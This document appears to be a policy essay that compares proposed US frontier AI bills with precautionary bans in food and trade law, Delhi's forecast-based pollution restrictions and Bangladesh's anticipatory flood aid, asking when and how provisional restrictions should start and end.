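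SAFE AI goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. It could require a given level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers resemble the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo modelled, although the bill leaves the limit to be set later.

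*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That wording would probably exclude a forecast of danger a year away, so the growth limits matter more for slower risks. It promises due process but does not describe an expiry date or a route of appeal.

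### Objections to the bills

Some supporters of private verifiers object to detailed government standards. In Capitol Releases' collection of reactions to the July bill, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that AI changes faster than any law can, so legislators should not try to write perfect rules and make them permanent. He wants competing verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years.

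The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed parts of the July bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to require binding government standards and independent audits. They argued that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to write the rules. FRONTIER only partly meets these demands. In the July text, the regulator sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer identifies its own risk thresholds. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, unlike SAFE AI.

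The groups also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state AI laws. The July bill overrode less. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, notes that states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. But they could not have added new rules on auditing, incident reporting or risk disclosure for frontier models. The critics had largely won this argument by December, when none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

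That leaves room for states to act first. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and that Trahan's revision added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The July definition covered help with weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control, so a Secretary could hardly have used it against a company just because AI was speeding up its research.

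Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed a mandatory wait before companies use new models for AI research, a stricter rule than anything in the July version of FRONTIER.

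Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with SAFE AI is the delay before most of its measures take effect. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the government could not use those measures until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, the limits on growth would come too late to slow its development. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the regulator hire evaluators and draft the limits immediately, and by bringing the limits into force early if forecasts worsen.

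## Provisional bans in food safety and trade law

Governments have long restricted foods, animal drugs and pesticides before anyone could prove them dangerous. Exporters and manufacturers often sue, so judges have had to decide how much evidence a government needs, who should assess it, and how soon the government must review it. A provisional food measure needs only some evidence of a possible danger, whereas under the EU AI Act's safeguard procedure, an authority imposes provisional measures after finding that an AI system breaks the rules.

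### Four conditions in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has rules on health measures partly because a country can use a health scare to keep out foreign competitors. Its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. A member country must normally base such a rule on a risk assessment and cannot keep it without sufficient scientific evidence.

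Article 5.7 of the agreement makes an exception for provisional measures. In a 1999 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, divided the article into four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government relies on the pertinent information that is available, which can include other countries' measures.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
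4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two conditions apply when a government adopts the measure, and the other two apply for as long as the measure is in force. A measure that fails any of the four is unlawful.

Article 5.7 sets no expiry date for provisional measures. Instead, it requires governments to seek the missing evidence, and the WTO's Appellate Body treats the lack of evidence as temporary. In a 2008 ruling, the Appellate Body said that a government should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them. The government does not have to guarantee results, and the Appellate Body would make allowances for urgency in an emergency.

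### Moths, apples and missing research

The 1999 ruling concerned Japan's import rules to keep out the codling moth, a pest that attacks fruit and walnuts. Japan accepted American produce treated to kill the moth, but exporters had to prove that the treatment worked on each variety, even if it had worked on another variety of the same fruit.

Test results had sometimes differed between varieties. An expert advising the WTO pointed out that each time, a confirmatory test showed that the treatment still worked well enough. But he thought the United States' assumption that one treatment would work on every variety was no more scientific, and he regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to find out.

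Japan argued that its requirement was at least a valid provisional measure, but the Appellate Body found that it failed the third and fourth conditions. The information Japan had collected did not address whether differences between varieties changed the effect of the treatment. The missing information would have been relatively easy to collect, so about four years without a proper review was too long. The time limit is not fixed, because a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the information is to get. A regulator waiting for an eight-month laboratory trial should therefore get more time than one that could settle the question in a week.

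Japan's requirement for apricots, pears, plums and quinces failed because its risk assessment never mentioned testing by variety. The agreement requires a pest risk assessment to evaluate how likely the pest is to arrive and spread under each measure the government might apply. These evaluations are in effect conditional forecasts, though a government can express them in words rather than numbers. Abaluck's proposal for AI would require only an estimate of the risk if the company carries on as planned.

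Japan lost a second case in 2003, this time on the first condition. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, it accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and were inspected three times a year. But scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years, and their evidence indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were unlikely to spread it. The WTO's Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether in numbers or in words, so some uncertainty about a well-studied risk does not meet the condition.

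Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 would probably have met this first condition, because the tests were inconclusive, but the lack of a review date would have made the fourth harder to meet.

### When evidence stops being sufficient

The longest dispute over provisional measures concerns beef from cattle given hormones to speed their growth. The EU banned the meat, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU because its ban lacked a valid risk assessment. According to the European Commission (2016), the assessment for five of the six hormones did not focus specifically enough on residues in meat, and nobody had done one for the sixth.

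The EU kept the ban and missed its deadline to comply. The United States then imposed 100% duties on EU products worth $116.8 million a year. *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a summary by the US trade representative's office, explains that the $116.8 million was an estimate of the annual harm to US exports.

Meanwhile, to find the missing evidence, the European Commission funded studies of all six hormones and asked the United States, Canada and the industry for data, according to the EU's *Directive 2003/74* (2003). The directive banned one hormone definitively and the other five provisionally, as reported by CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The EU now relied on Article 5.7 for the provisional bans.

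In the first case, the EU had argued that there was enough evidence to assess the five hormones, but now it argued that there was too little. An international expert committee, JECFA, had also assessed them, and four of them had international standards. The WTO panel that first heard the new case therefore wanted a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the basics of existing knowledge into question.

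In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that test as too strict. New evidence from a qualified and respected source need only cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. It does not have to overturn the old science. The mere possibility of more research does not count, because more research is always possible.

The judges used the example of children before puberty. A 1994 study measured their natural levels of the hormone oestradiol with a test 100 times as sensitive as the usual one, and found much less of it than scientists had assumed. If a child's body makes a tenth as much of a hormone as assumed, a given residue in meat is ten times as large relative to what the body makes. One expert called the new test a "quantum leap". Another said nobody had validated it adequately, but accepted that boys' levels were lower than previously thought.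 The panel had dismissed the study, partly because it covered only oestradiol and not the five hormones under the provisional ban. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further into whether the result mattered for those five.

The choice of experts also affected the outcome. The Appellate Body found that two of them, including the one who doubted the new test, compromised the panel's impartiality because they had worked with JECFA, whose assessments the EU was disputing.

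Disagreement between experts does not by itself make evidence insufficient. If a government can still carry out a risk assessment, it must, and it may base its measure on a minority view from a qualified and respected source. This rule would probably let a government rely on either of the two panels of AI forecasters discussed earlier, which makes the choice of certifier even more important.

The Appellate Body never decided whether the hormone ban was lawful, because the panel had made too many errors and the facts were too contested. The United States and Canada, which had invested a lot of time and money in the case, complained about this (WTO, 2008). The question was still unresolved in 2009, when the United States and the EU made a deal that opened the EU market to more hormone-free beef and suspended further litigation. USTR lists the dispute as pending.

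### The EU's rule and the antibiotics case

Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), known as the General Food Law, lets authorities adopt provisional measures when an assessment of the available information identifies a possibility of harm to health "but scientific uncertainty persists". The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary to reach the level of protection the EU has chosen. Authorities must review them within a reasonable time, which depends on the risk and on the kind of information they still need.

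Article 7's trigger is easier to meet than the WTO's, because scientists can be uncertain about a risk even when they have enough evidence to assess it. A measure could therefore satisfy Article 7 and still break trade law if the EU defended it only as a provisional measure.

A case about antibiotics in animal feed led EU judges to explain how much evidence a precautionary measure requires. In December 1998 the EU banned the use of four antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. Doctors also used these drugs to treat people, and the EU feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on. It called the ban an interim measure. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four drugs, sued in case T-13/99. Alpharma, which made another, brought a parallel case.

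The EU's scientific committee had not supported the ban on virginiamycin. It had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it, and that a full assessment would have to wait for measurements of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as new evidence of this transfer, but the committee said the study contained nothing new.

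The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that under the ruling an authority cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk or scientifically unverified conjecture. But it does not need conclusive proof that the risk is real or of how serious the harm would be, and it does not have to wait for harm to appear.

The court's reasons resemble the option-value argument. It described antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible, whereas the EU could restore a feed additive to the market. Doctors in Denmark did not yet use virginiamycin's class of antibiotics to treat infections, so the ban there mainly preserved a future treatment.

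### Who assesses the risk and who accepts it

The General Food Law separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessors use the available scientific evidence to describe the danger independently, objectively and transparently. Risk managers decide what to do about it, and may also consider other legitimate factors. The court divided the work the same way in Pfizer's case, with experts estimating how probable and serious the harm is and politicians deciding how much risk society should accept. It reasoned that scientists have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, so their expertise alone does not entitle them to exercise public power.

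Under the cost-loss rule, experts would estimate the probability and size of the harm and how much of it a ban would prevent. Politicians would weigh these estimates against the ban's cost and choose the threshold.

The experts must give a reasoned analysis, and the politicians can reject their advice only with reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The court found that the EU had met this standard for virginiamycin, because it had drawn on the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. Segnana approves of this because it leaves the final decision with politicians but still gives judges something to check.

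However, the court applied its own rule leniently. The committee gave no reasons in its reply about the rat study, so the reply did not count as a scientific opinion, and the EU had no other independent opinion on the study. In Alpharma's case, the committee had given no opinion on the drug. The court accepted both bans anyway, finding that the EU already knew enough from its work on related drugs and from other bodies' reports. Because both test cases qualified for an exemption that the court called exceptional, the rule may not restrain a determined government much.

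Under the General Food Law, independent scientists assess risks and public authorities decide how to respond, whereas AI companies usually do both themselves.

These legal tests depend on scientific indications that harm is possible, not on numerical forecasts. The court spoke of assessing the "degree of probability" but did not require a number or set a threshold. Governments can therefore act when any figure would be little more than a guess, but nobody can score the forecast afterwards. If the EU had put the chance that hormone residues harm children at 5% in 2003, each later review could have raised or lowered that figure. The EU stated only that the evidence was incomplete, so a reviewer who finds it still incomplete has no clear reason to change anything.

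### Pesticides and bees

The EU's restrictions on neonicotinoids show that a precautionary measure can become stricter on review. Plants absorb these insecticides, so coating a seed protects the whole plant, but some of the chemical also reaches the pollen and nectar. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks for the EU, identified high acute risks to honeybees from some uses of three neonicotinoids. It lacked the data to reach a conclusion on other uses.

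The member states could not agree, so the Commission decided. From December 2013 it banned most uses of the three chemicals on crops that attract bees, such as maize and oilseed rape, and promised to start reviewing new evidence within two years. EFSA finished that review in February 2018, more than four years after the restrictions began, and concluded that most uses posed a risk to wild bees and honeybees. The EU then banned all outdoor use.

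The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged the 2013 restrictions in a lower EU court and lost in May 2018. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021. But on the day it upheld those restrictions, the lower court partly annulled similar ones on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their impact beforehand. Even a precautionary measure therefore needs some prior analysis of its effects.

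Farmers in many countries kept using the chemicals under emergency exemptions. EU pesticide law lets a country authorise a product for up to 120 days against a danger it cannot control by other reasonable means. The European Court of Auditors counted 206 such authorisations for the three neonicotinoids between 2013 and 2019. After aphids spread a virus through French sugar beet in 2020, France changed its law so that farmers could use treated seed again. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that countries could not use the emergency procedure to allow seeds treated with products the EU had expressly banned.

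Exemptions can limit the damage when a restriction is more expensive than expected. But repeated exemptions can make a measure much weaker than it looks, even though no one has found that the danger has passed. An AI regulator that let companies apply for exemptions from a training pause could have the same problem, so it would need to publish how many it granted and why.

### Do provisional measures end?

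No one seems to have systematically counted how many provisional food and pesticide measures governments have lifted, or how long the measures lasted. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because a measure that a government drops after a year is unlikely to reach a court. The cases do show that some measures end and others last for decades.

| EU measure | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
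| Export ban on British beef | 1996 | Partly lifted in 1999, fully in 2006 |
| "Interim" ban on four antibiotics in feed | 1998 | Replaced by a wider ban |
| Provisional ban on five hormones in beef | 2003 | Still in force |
| Checks on Japanese food after Fukushima | 2011 | Eased in stages and lifted in 2023 |
| Restrictions on three neonicotinoids | 2013 | Extended to all outdoor use in 2018 |

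The hormone ban is the clearest example of a provisional measure that became permanent in practice, and its provisional part is now 23 years old. In 2007 EFSA reviewed the new data and found no grounds to revise the earlier assessments, which had judged the evidence on the five hormones incomplete. The review therefore left the reason for the ban in place without showing that the hormones were harmful. *Hormones in Meat*, a guidance page from Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI), still presents the prohibition as current law.

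The EU has also expanded its ban on antibiotics in feed, which since 2006 has covered all antibiotics used to make animals grow faster. According to the Veblen Institute, a ban on importing meat produced with these drugs was due to take effect in September 2026. Euronews' *EU to ban Brazilian meat imports from September* (2026) reports that national experts voted to stop imports of Brazilian meat because of the drugs. This expansion is weaker evidence of inertia, since the EU passed new laws each time instead of leaving the 1998 measure unchanged. The neonicotinoid restrictions also lasted because a review confirmed the danger.

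Inspectors could measure radioactivity in Japanese food directly, and as the readings fell, the EU could remove products and regions from its list. British authorities could likewise count cases of mad cow disease. It is harder to measure whether small hormone residues cause a few extra cancers decades later. The EU cited the long delay before cancers appear as one of the gaps in the evidence. An exit rule that requires evidence about these cancers may never be met.

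It also matters who wants the measure to end. American beef producers had a strong reason to fight the hormone ban. But the 2009 deal gave producers who avoided hormones better access to the EU market, which left the United States with less reason to go back to court. The deal resolved much of the trade dispute but left the scientific question open. An expiry date, like the one on emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would have forced the EU to justify the ban again even if no one sued.

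### The risks of precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict anything that might be harmful until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein argued that this is incoherent because restrictions and inaction can also be harmful, so the principle, applied consistently, would forbid every option. He thought people overlook this because they notice some dangers, especially new ones and those they can readily picture, much more easily than others.

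The measures in this section carried such risks. Farmers who cannot use coated seeds may spray other insecticides, some of which also harm bees. When Danish farmers stopped giving animals antibiotics for growth, more young pigs needed antibiotics for diarrhoea. The trade-off still seems to have been favourable, because a review for the World Health Organization found that total antibiotic use in Danish livestock had fallen by about half from its peak.

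Defenders of EU law can answer that Article 7 differs from the principle Sunstein attacked. It allows but does not oblige authorities to act, and it requires a proportionate measure and a later review. The fipronil judgment shows that courts sometimes enforce the duty to consider a measure's effects. Trade law has a similar safeguard in Article 5.6. A measure breaches that article if a feasible alternative would give the same protection and restrict trade significantly less.

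This answers only part of the objection, because both proportionality tests take the chosen level of protection as given. Suppose a ban costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 million of expected harm. It would fail the cost-loss rule. But if a government has decided to accept no risk from a substance, and only a ban achieves that, the ban would pass the test in Article 5.6 because no milder alternative gives the same protection.

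In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein rejected the broad precautionary principle but defended a narrower one for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. Many proposed AI safeguards concern harms of that size.

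## Delhi's pollution restrictions based on air-quality forecasts

In Delhi, officials can close building sites and keep older cars off the road when forecasters expect bad air. In the winter of 2025–26 they did this three times, and each time they lifted the strictest measures within three weeks.

The restrictions belong to the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP), which India's government introduced in 2017 for Delhi and the surrounding National Capital Region. *Northern India Braces For Toxic Winter Pollution, Despite Improved Delhi Plan* (Lavakare, 2026) explains that winds slow every autumn while farmers in neighbouring states burn crop stubble. A layer of warm air then traps the smoke and the city's own fumes near the ground.

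### The stages and who orders them

The plan has four stages, based on Delhi's air quality index (AQI), which combines the levels of several pollutants into one number that rises as the air gets worse. Each stage adds measures to those in the earlier stages. *Implementation of the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP)* (2025), from the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), a statutory body, sets out the measures. The Stage IV examples below come from a 2024 order described in Outlook Business' *SC Directs Delhi-NCR States to Enforce GRAP-4*.

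| Stage | AQI | Examples of new measures |
|---|---|---|
| I, "poor" | 201–300 | Stricter enforcement of rules on dust, exhaust fumes and burning waste; no work on larger building sites that have not registered for remote monitoring |
| II, "very poor" | 301–400 | Limits on diesel generators; higher parking fees; no older diesel buses from neighbouring states; staggered hours in public offices |
| III, "severe" | 401–450 | No excavation, demolition or bricklaying on most sites; stone crushers and mines close; limits on older cars; online classes as an option for younger pupils |
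| IV, "severe+" | Above 450 | No trucks in Delhi unless they carry essentials or use cleaner fuel; construction stops on public projects too |

A sub-committee of the commission decides when to start and end each stage. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) and the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology (IITM), which supply the forecasts, each hold one of its 12 seats, according to CAQM's *Re-Constitution of Sub-Committee for implementation of Revised Graded Response Action plan (GRAP)* (2025). The commission has four seats, central and state pollution-control bodies have five, and a health adviser has one. The businesses that lose work have none. Because the forecasters help make the decision, the plan separates risk assessment from risk management less clearly than EU food law does.

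### From measured pollution to forecasts

Until 2022, officials acted only after the concentration of fine particles had reached a set limit. A revision that took effect that October let them act on forecasts. Accounts differ on whether the new rule requires early action or only permits it. A legal note on Mondaq describes restrictions starting "at least three days" before the air quality index reaches the forecast level, while NDTV reported that they could start up to three days before.

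On 19 October 2022, the commission ordered Stage II restrictions the full three days ahead because forecasters expected the AQI to pass 300 on 22 October (CAQM, 2022).

The November 2025 schedule requires the commission to start a stage before the AQI reaches the forecast level, provided the higher level is likely to last, but does not specify how many days before. If the AQI passes a threshold without having been forecast to, the commission must immediately start whatever measures it can. The schedule does not define "likely" or specify how long the higher level must last.

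The same four stages were in use in November 2026. On 6 November the AQI was 382, still in the Stage II range, but IITM forecast "severe" air from 7 to 9 November, and the commission ordered Stage III that day (Mufti 2026, *GRAP-3 curbs imposed across Delhi-NCR*). The commission had been slower to order Stage II. It issued no order when the AQI reached 344 on 29 October, and the AQI fell to 117 two days later. It ordered Stage II on 2 November, when the AQI was back at 324. Waiting had avoided several days of restrictions for a short spike, but it left no lead time before the next one.

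The 2025 revision, which came two days after the Supreme Court said the commission could act proactively, also moved some measures to lower stages. For example, public offices now stagger their hours at Stage II instead of Stage III. Lowering a measure's threshold makes it start sooner even if forecasts don't improve, but it also makes the measure apply more often.

### November 2024, day by day

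Delhi's AQI passed 400 on 12 November 2024, according to LawStreet's account of the later court hearing. That was high enough for Stage III. The AQI was 418 at 4 pm on 13 November. The sub-committee met but did not order Stage III, because the IMD expected the air to improve. It ordered Stage III on 14 November.

On Sunday 17 November, the AQI rose from 441 at 4 pm to 457 at 7 pm, and the commission ordered Stage IV from 8 am the next day.

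The Supreme Court heard the case that Monday. In the exchange reported in LiveLaw's *Delhi Air Quality Crisis* (2024), the commission's lawyer explained that the commission studied the forecast for the next three days. Justice Abhay Oka replied that it should have imposed Stage III as soon as the AQI passed 400, adding, "if it improves you can go back to stage II." According to SCC Online's *GRAP Stage IV Actions to tackle 'Severe+' Air Quality Crisis*, the court found that waiting for the air to improve had violated its 2018 order on preventive measures.

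The commission had used a forecast to postpone a measure that was already warranted by the observed pollution. Oka's objection implies that officials should be able to use a forecast to start a restriction early, but not to delay one. This makes sense when a few unnecessary days of restrictions do less harm than a few days of unrestricted smog, and when officials can easily reverse the decision.

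The court then made the decision harder to reverse. It ordered Stage IV to continue even if the AQI fell below 450 (Daily Pioneer, *SC directs Delhi-NCR states to enforce GRAP-4*, 2024) and barred the authorities from relaxing the measures without its permission (The Hindu, *Supreme Court on Delhi air pollution*, 2024). On 28 November it refused to relax anything except the rules for schools, and asked the commission to propose how to move down to Stage III or II, perhaps by combining measures from different stages. On 5 December, 17 days after Stage IV began, the court let the commission return to Stage II.

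Court supervision gave the public an outside check on a commission that had acted late. But officials may hesitate to start a restriction if they expect to lose control over when it ends, which would undermine the court's demand for early action.

The commission has continued to leave itself little time to act. On 8 November 2025 it held off on ordering Stage III because the AQI had fallen from 391 to 365 during the day, according to Daily Pioneer's *CAQM holds back GRAP Stage III amidst better air readings* (2025). It ordered Stage III three days later. On 13 December 2025 pollution rose so fast that the commission ordered Stages III and IV on the same day.

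### Whether the forecasts and restrictions work

The forecasts behind these orders are hard to score because they give expected categories without probabilities. Anyone can check a forecast of "severe" air on a named day, but the first Stage III order, on 29 October 2022, relied on a forecast that the air would fluctuate between "very poor" and "severe" (CAQM 2022). That range covers all index values from 301 to 450, so the forecast was very unlikely to be wrong in a bad week.

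*Four winters of GRAP* (Kumar, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how air quality changes after an order. It compared Delhi's average AQI in the week before and the week after 12 moves up to Stage III or IV since October 2022. The average was higher afterwards in ten cases. *New GRAP actions failed to curb Delhi-NCR pollution* (Hindustan Times, 2026) presented this as a failure of the measures.

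The data do not establish that. Officials impose these stages when they expect pollution to rise, so a rise may only mean that the forecast was right. After the order of 29 October 2022, for example, the weekly average rose by 100 points. Kumar cautions that his figures do not show what would have happened without the plan.

The average fell in the other two cases, from 355 to 324 in December 2022 and from 356 to 345 in January 2024. The forecasts could have been false alarms, or the restrictions could have worked. A forecast that prompts a successful measure can look wrong because the measure changed the outcome.

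Even a modest effect from the restrictions could make a correct forecast of "severe" air look like a false alarm. Delhi's environment minister, Manjinder Singh Sirsa, says that 60–65% of the city's winter pollution comes from or is influenced by surrounding areas. Suppose that 40% is local, that restrictions cut the local part by a fifth, and that the AQI falls in proportion. The AQI would then be 8% lower, so a day that would have reached 420 would reach only 386, which is below the "severe" range.

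The same 8% reduction would not be visible in a week when pollution rose sharply. After the order of 2 November 2023, the weekly average rose from 317 to 431. If the restrictions had lowered it by 8%, it would have reached 468 without them, but an observer would see only the rise of 114 points. As with an AI pause, forecasts with and without the restrictions would at least show how much the commission expected them to reduce pollution.

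Kumar finds no consistent improvement over whole winters. The average AQI was 280 in 2022–23 and 304, 285 and 295 in the next three winters. This evidence is also weak, because weather and emissions change from year to year, but it makes a large benefit less likely.

### Compliance and lost work

Poor enforcement may explain part of the disappointing record. In November 2024, commissioners appointed by the Supreme Court checked whether the authorities were applying Stage IV. The judges said the findings showed an "abject failure", according to Daily Pioneer's *All GRAP IV curbs except those concerning schools to continue* (2024). Trucks were among the main problems. WebJosh's *Delhi air pollution* (2024) reports that the commission had asked officials, including Delhi's police commissioner, to explain themselves. In the cost-loss rule, weak enforcement lowers e, the share of the damage that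 a measure prevents, while the firms that obey still pay the full cost.

Construction workers paid by the day lose income as soon as a site closes. On 25 November 2024 the Supreme Court ordered the states to provide for them. The commission has also counted disruption as a reason to ease restrictions. In its review of 6 November 2022, it cited their effect on the public, along with cleaner air and a more favourable forecast (CAQM, 2022).

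These costs have grown under a newer policy that follows fixed dates instead of daily forecasts. In *Delhi's winter, fought on a calendar* (Sirsa, 2026), the minister argues that smog is seasonal and that the government should prepare for it as it does for the monsoon. From 1 November 2026, half of office staff work from home and parking charges double, whatever the AQI. Dust-raising construction stops until the end of January, and all construction stops from 10 December to 20 January. Sirsa acknowledges that builders lose weeks of work and labourers lose days of pay.

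Fixed dates are a reasonable substitute for forecasts when the event is very common. In each of the four winters Kumar studied, Delhi spent about 78–83% of days at Stage II or above, so Stage II measures imposed by date would seldom be unnecessary. The 92-day construction ban is harder to justify on these grounds, because Delhi spent only 42 days at Stage III or IV in the previous winter. However, fixed dates let builders plan ahead and prevent disputes about whether a forecast was good enough.

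### Why these restrictions end

CAQM's published list of orders shows that it started a stage 11 times between April 2025 and January 2026 and had withdrawn all 11 by mid-March. Two of the Stage I orders lasted two days. Stage III was in force from 11 to 26 November, from 13 December to 2 January, and from 16 to 22 January.

The January withdrawal is typical of how restrictions end when the court does not intervene. The AQI fell from 378 on 20 January to 330 and then 322, according to Construction World's *CAQM Lifts Stage III GRAP Curbs As Delhi-NCR Air Improves* (2026). The commission lifted Stage IV on 20 January and Stage III on the day the AQI reached 322, after checking both the forecast and the readings.

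Delhi does not lift a stage of restrictions at the first good reading. In November 2026 it kept Stage III after a brief improvement because forecasters expected the air to worsen again (Outlook India, *Delhi AQI Today, November 17*, 2026). Stage II was still in force on 26 November at an AQI of 226, a Stage I level (Outlook India, *Delhi AQI Stays 'Poor' At 226 As GRAP Stage II Continues*, 2026). Waiting to lift restrictions adds some days of restrictions, but it prevents the repeated stopping and starting that a single threshold could cause in Abaluck's scheme for AI.

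An AI regulator would find it hard to lift restrictions the way Delhi does, because the city's monitoring stations report air quality every hour, while laboratory trials of biological risk can take months. Delhi also faces the same decision several times every winter, so the commission can learn from its mistakes and the court can correct them. But the city entered the severe stages only 12 times in four winters, too few to determine how well the restrictions work.

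Delhi's smog clears when the weather changes, but a model that has a dangerous capability keeps it. A regulator could therefore lift the safeguards only if the forecast had been wrong or if something else had made the capability less dangerous. Builders and drivers in Delhi can also see for themselves when the air has cleared and the reason for the restrictions has gone, whereas people outside an AI company can't see that a predicted capability has failed to appear.

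## Flood aid in Bangladesh and earthquake advisories in Japan

Officials in Bangladesh and Japan act on flood and earthquake forecasts under rules they wrote beforehand. River forecasters in Bangladesh learn within days whether a predicted flood has come. Japanese officials who warn that a great earthquake has become more likely could issue such warnings for centuries without a great earthquake following any of them, and their stated probability could still be right.

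### Two triggers for one flood

In an average year, floods cover about a quarter of Bangladesh. Every four or five years, a severe flood may cover more than 60%. Relief has often come late. After the 2019 flood, cash from the UN's emergency fund took about 100 days to reach households. In June 2020, UN agencies and the Bangladesh Red Crescent agreed on a plan to act sooner in five districts along the Jamuna River. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action Pilot* (2020), set in advance which forecasts would start the aid, who would receive it and who would pay.

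The plan has two triggers, both based on the river gauge at Bahadurabad. The readiness trigger requires a ten-day-ahead forecast that gives a more than 50% chance of the flow exceeding 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. A flow that large occurs about once in five years. The probability comes mainly from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide computer model. The activation trigger requires Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre to predict, five days ahead, that the water will rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The centre forecasts a single water level, without a probability.

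*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains why the trigger is 0.85 metres. People start leaving their homes when the water is about one metre above the danger level, which happens roughly once in ten years. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the trigger a little below one metre. AI companies use safety margins for the same purpose, but the planners in Bangladesh could base theirs on the forecasters' measured errors.

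A monitoring team led by the Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and certified when the river forecast met a trigger. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million, most of it for cash payments and the rest for animal feed, storage drums, and hygiene and health kits. CERF approved the agencies' proposals in advance, so nobody had to negotiate once the river rose.

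On 4 July 2020, the GloFAS forecast met the readiness trigger, and CERF allocated the money within four hours. On 11 July, the national centre predicted that the river would cross the activation level on 15 July. The river crossed that level a day early and stayed above it for six and a half days.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasts as very accurate. Hassan, who is more critical, found that they were within 15 centimetres up to three days ahead but tended to be 30 to 40 centimetres too low four or five days ahead. The river peaked 44 centimetres above the trigger, so an error of that size would not have changed the decision in 2020. In a smaller flood, it could have stopped the aid from going out.

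The readiness trigger looks weaker in Hassan's test on data since 1987. It would have fired five times, but the river reached the activation level after only two of those. It would also have missed three of the five floods that reached that level. The test covered few cases and used simulated river flows. The plan allowed for such misses by letting the second trigger work alone, although the Red Crescent could not have delivered its share of the cash without the extra days.

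The activation level may also need to change. The planners meant it to mark a rare flood, but the river crossed it in four of the five years to 2020. Hassan suggests that changes in the riverbed or the climate may be responsible.

### What the early cash did

The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of 23,434 households, enough for roughly two weeks' food. More than half received it on 14 July, and on average the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally. The agency had contacted about 38,000 households, but it could pay only those with a working account at bKash, a mobile-money company.

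This restriction gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks later, they surveyed 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and 2,235 that were on the same lists but had missed out because of their accounts.

| Outcome | Without the cash | Estimate with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took some action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
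| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey five months after the payment, so it relies on people's memories. By then, adults in the paid households were still eating better, but the differences in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared.

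The study was not randomised. The paid households had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on either group from before the flood. The results barely changed when the researchers looked only at payments made on the first day, before better-organised families had time to reactivate an account.

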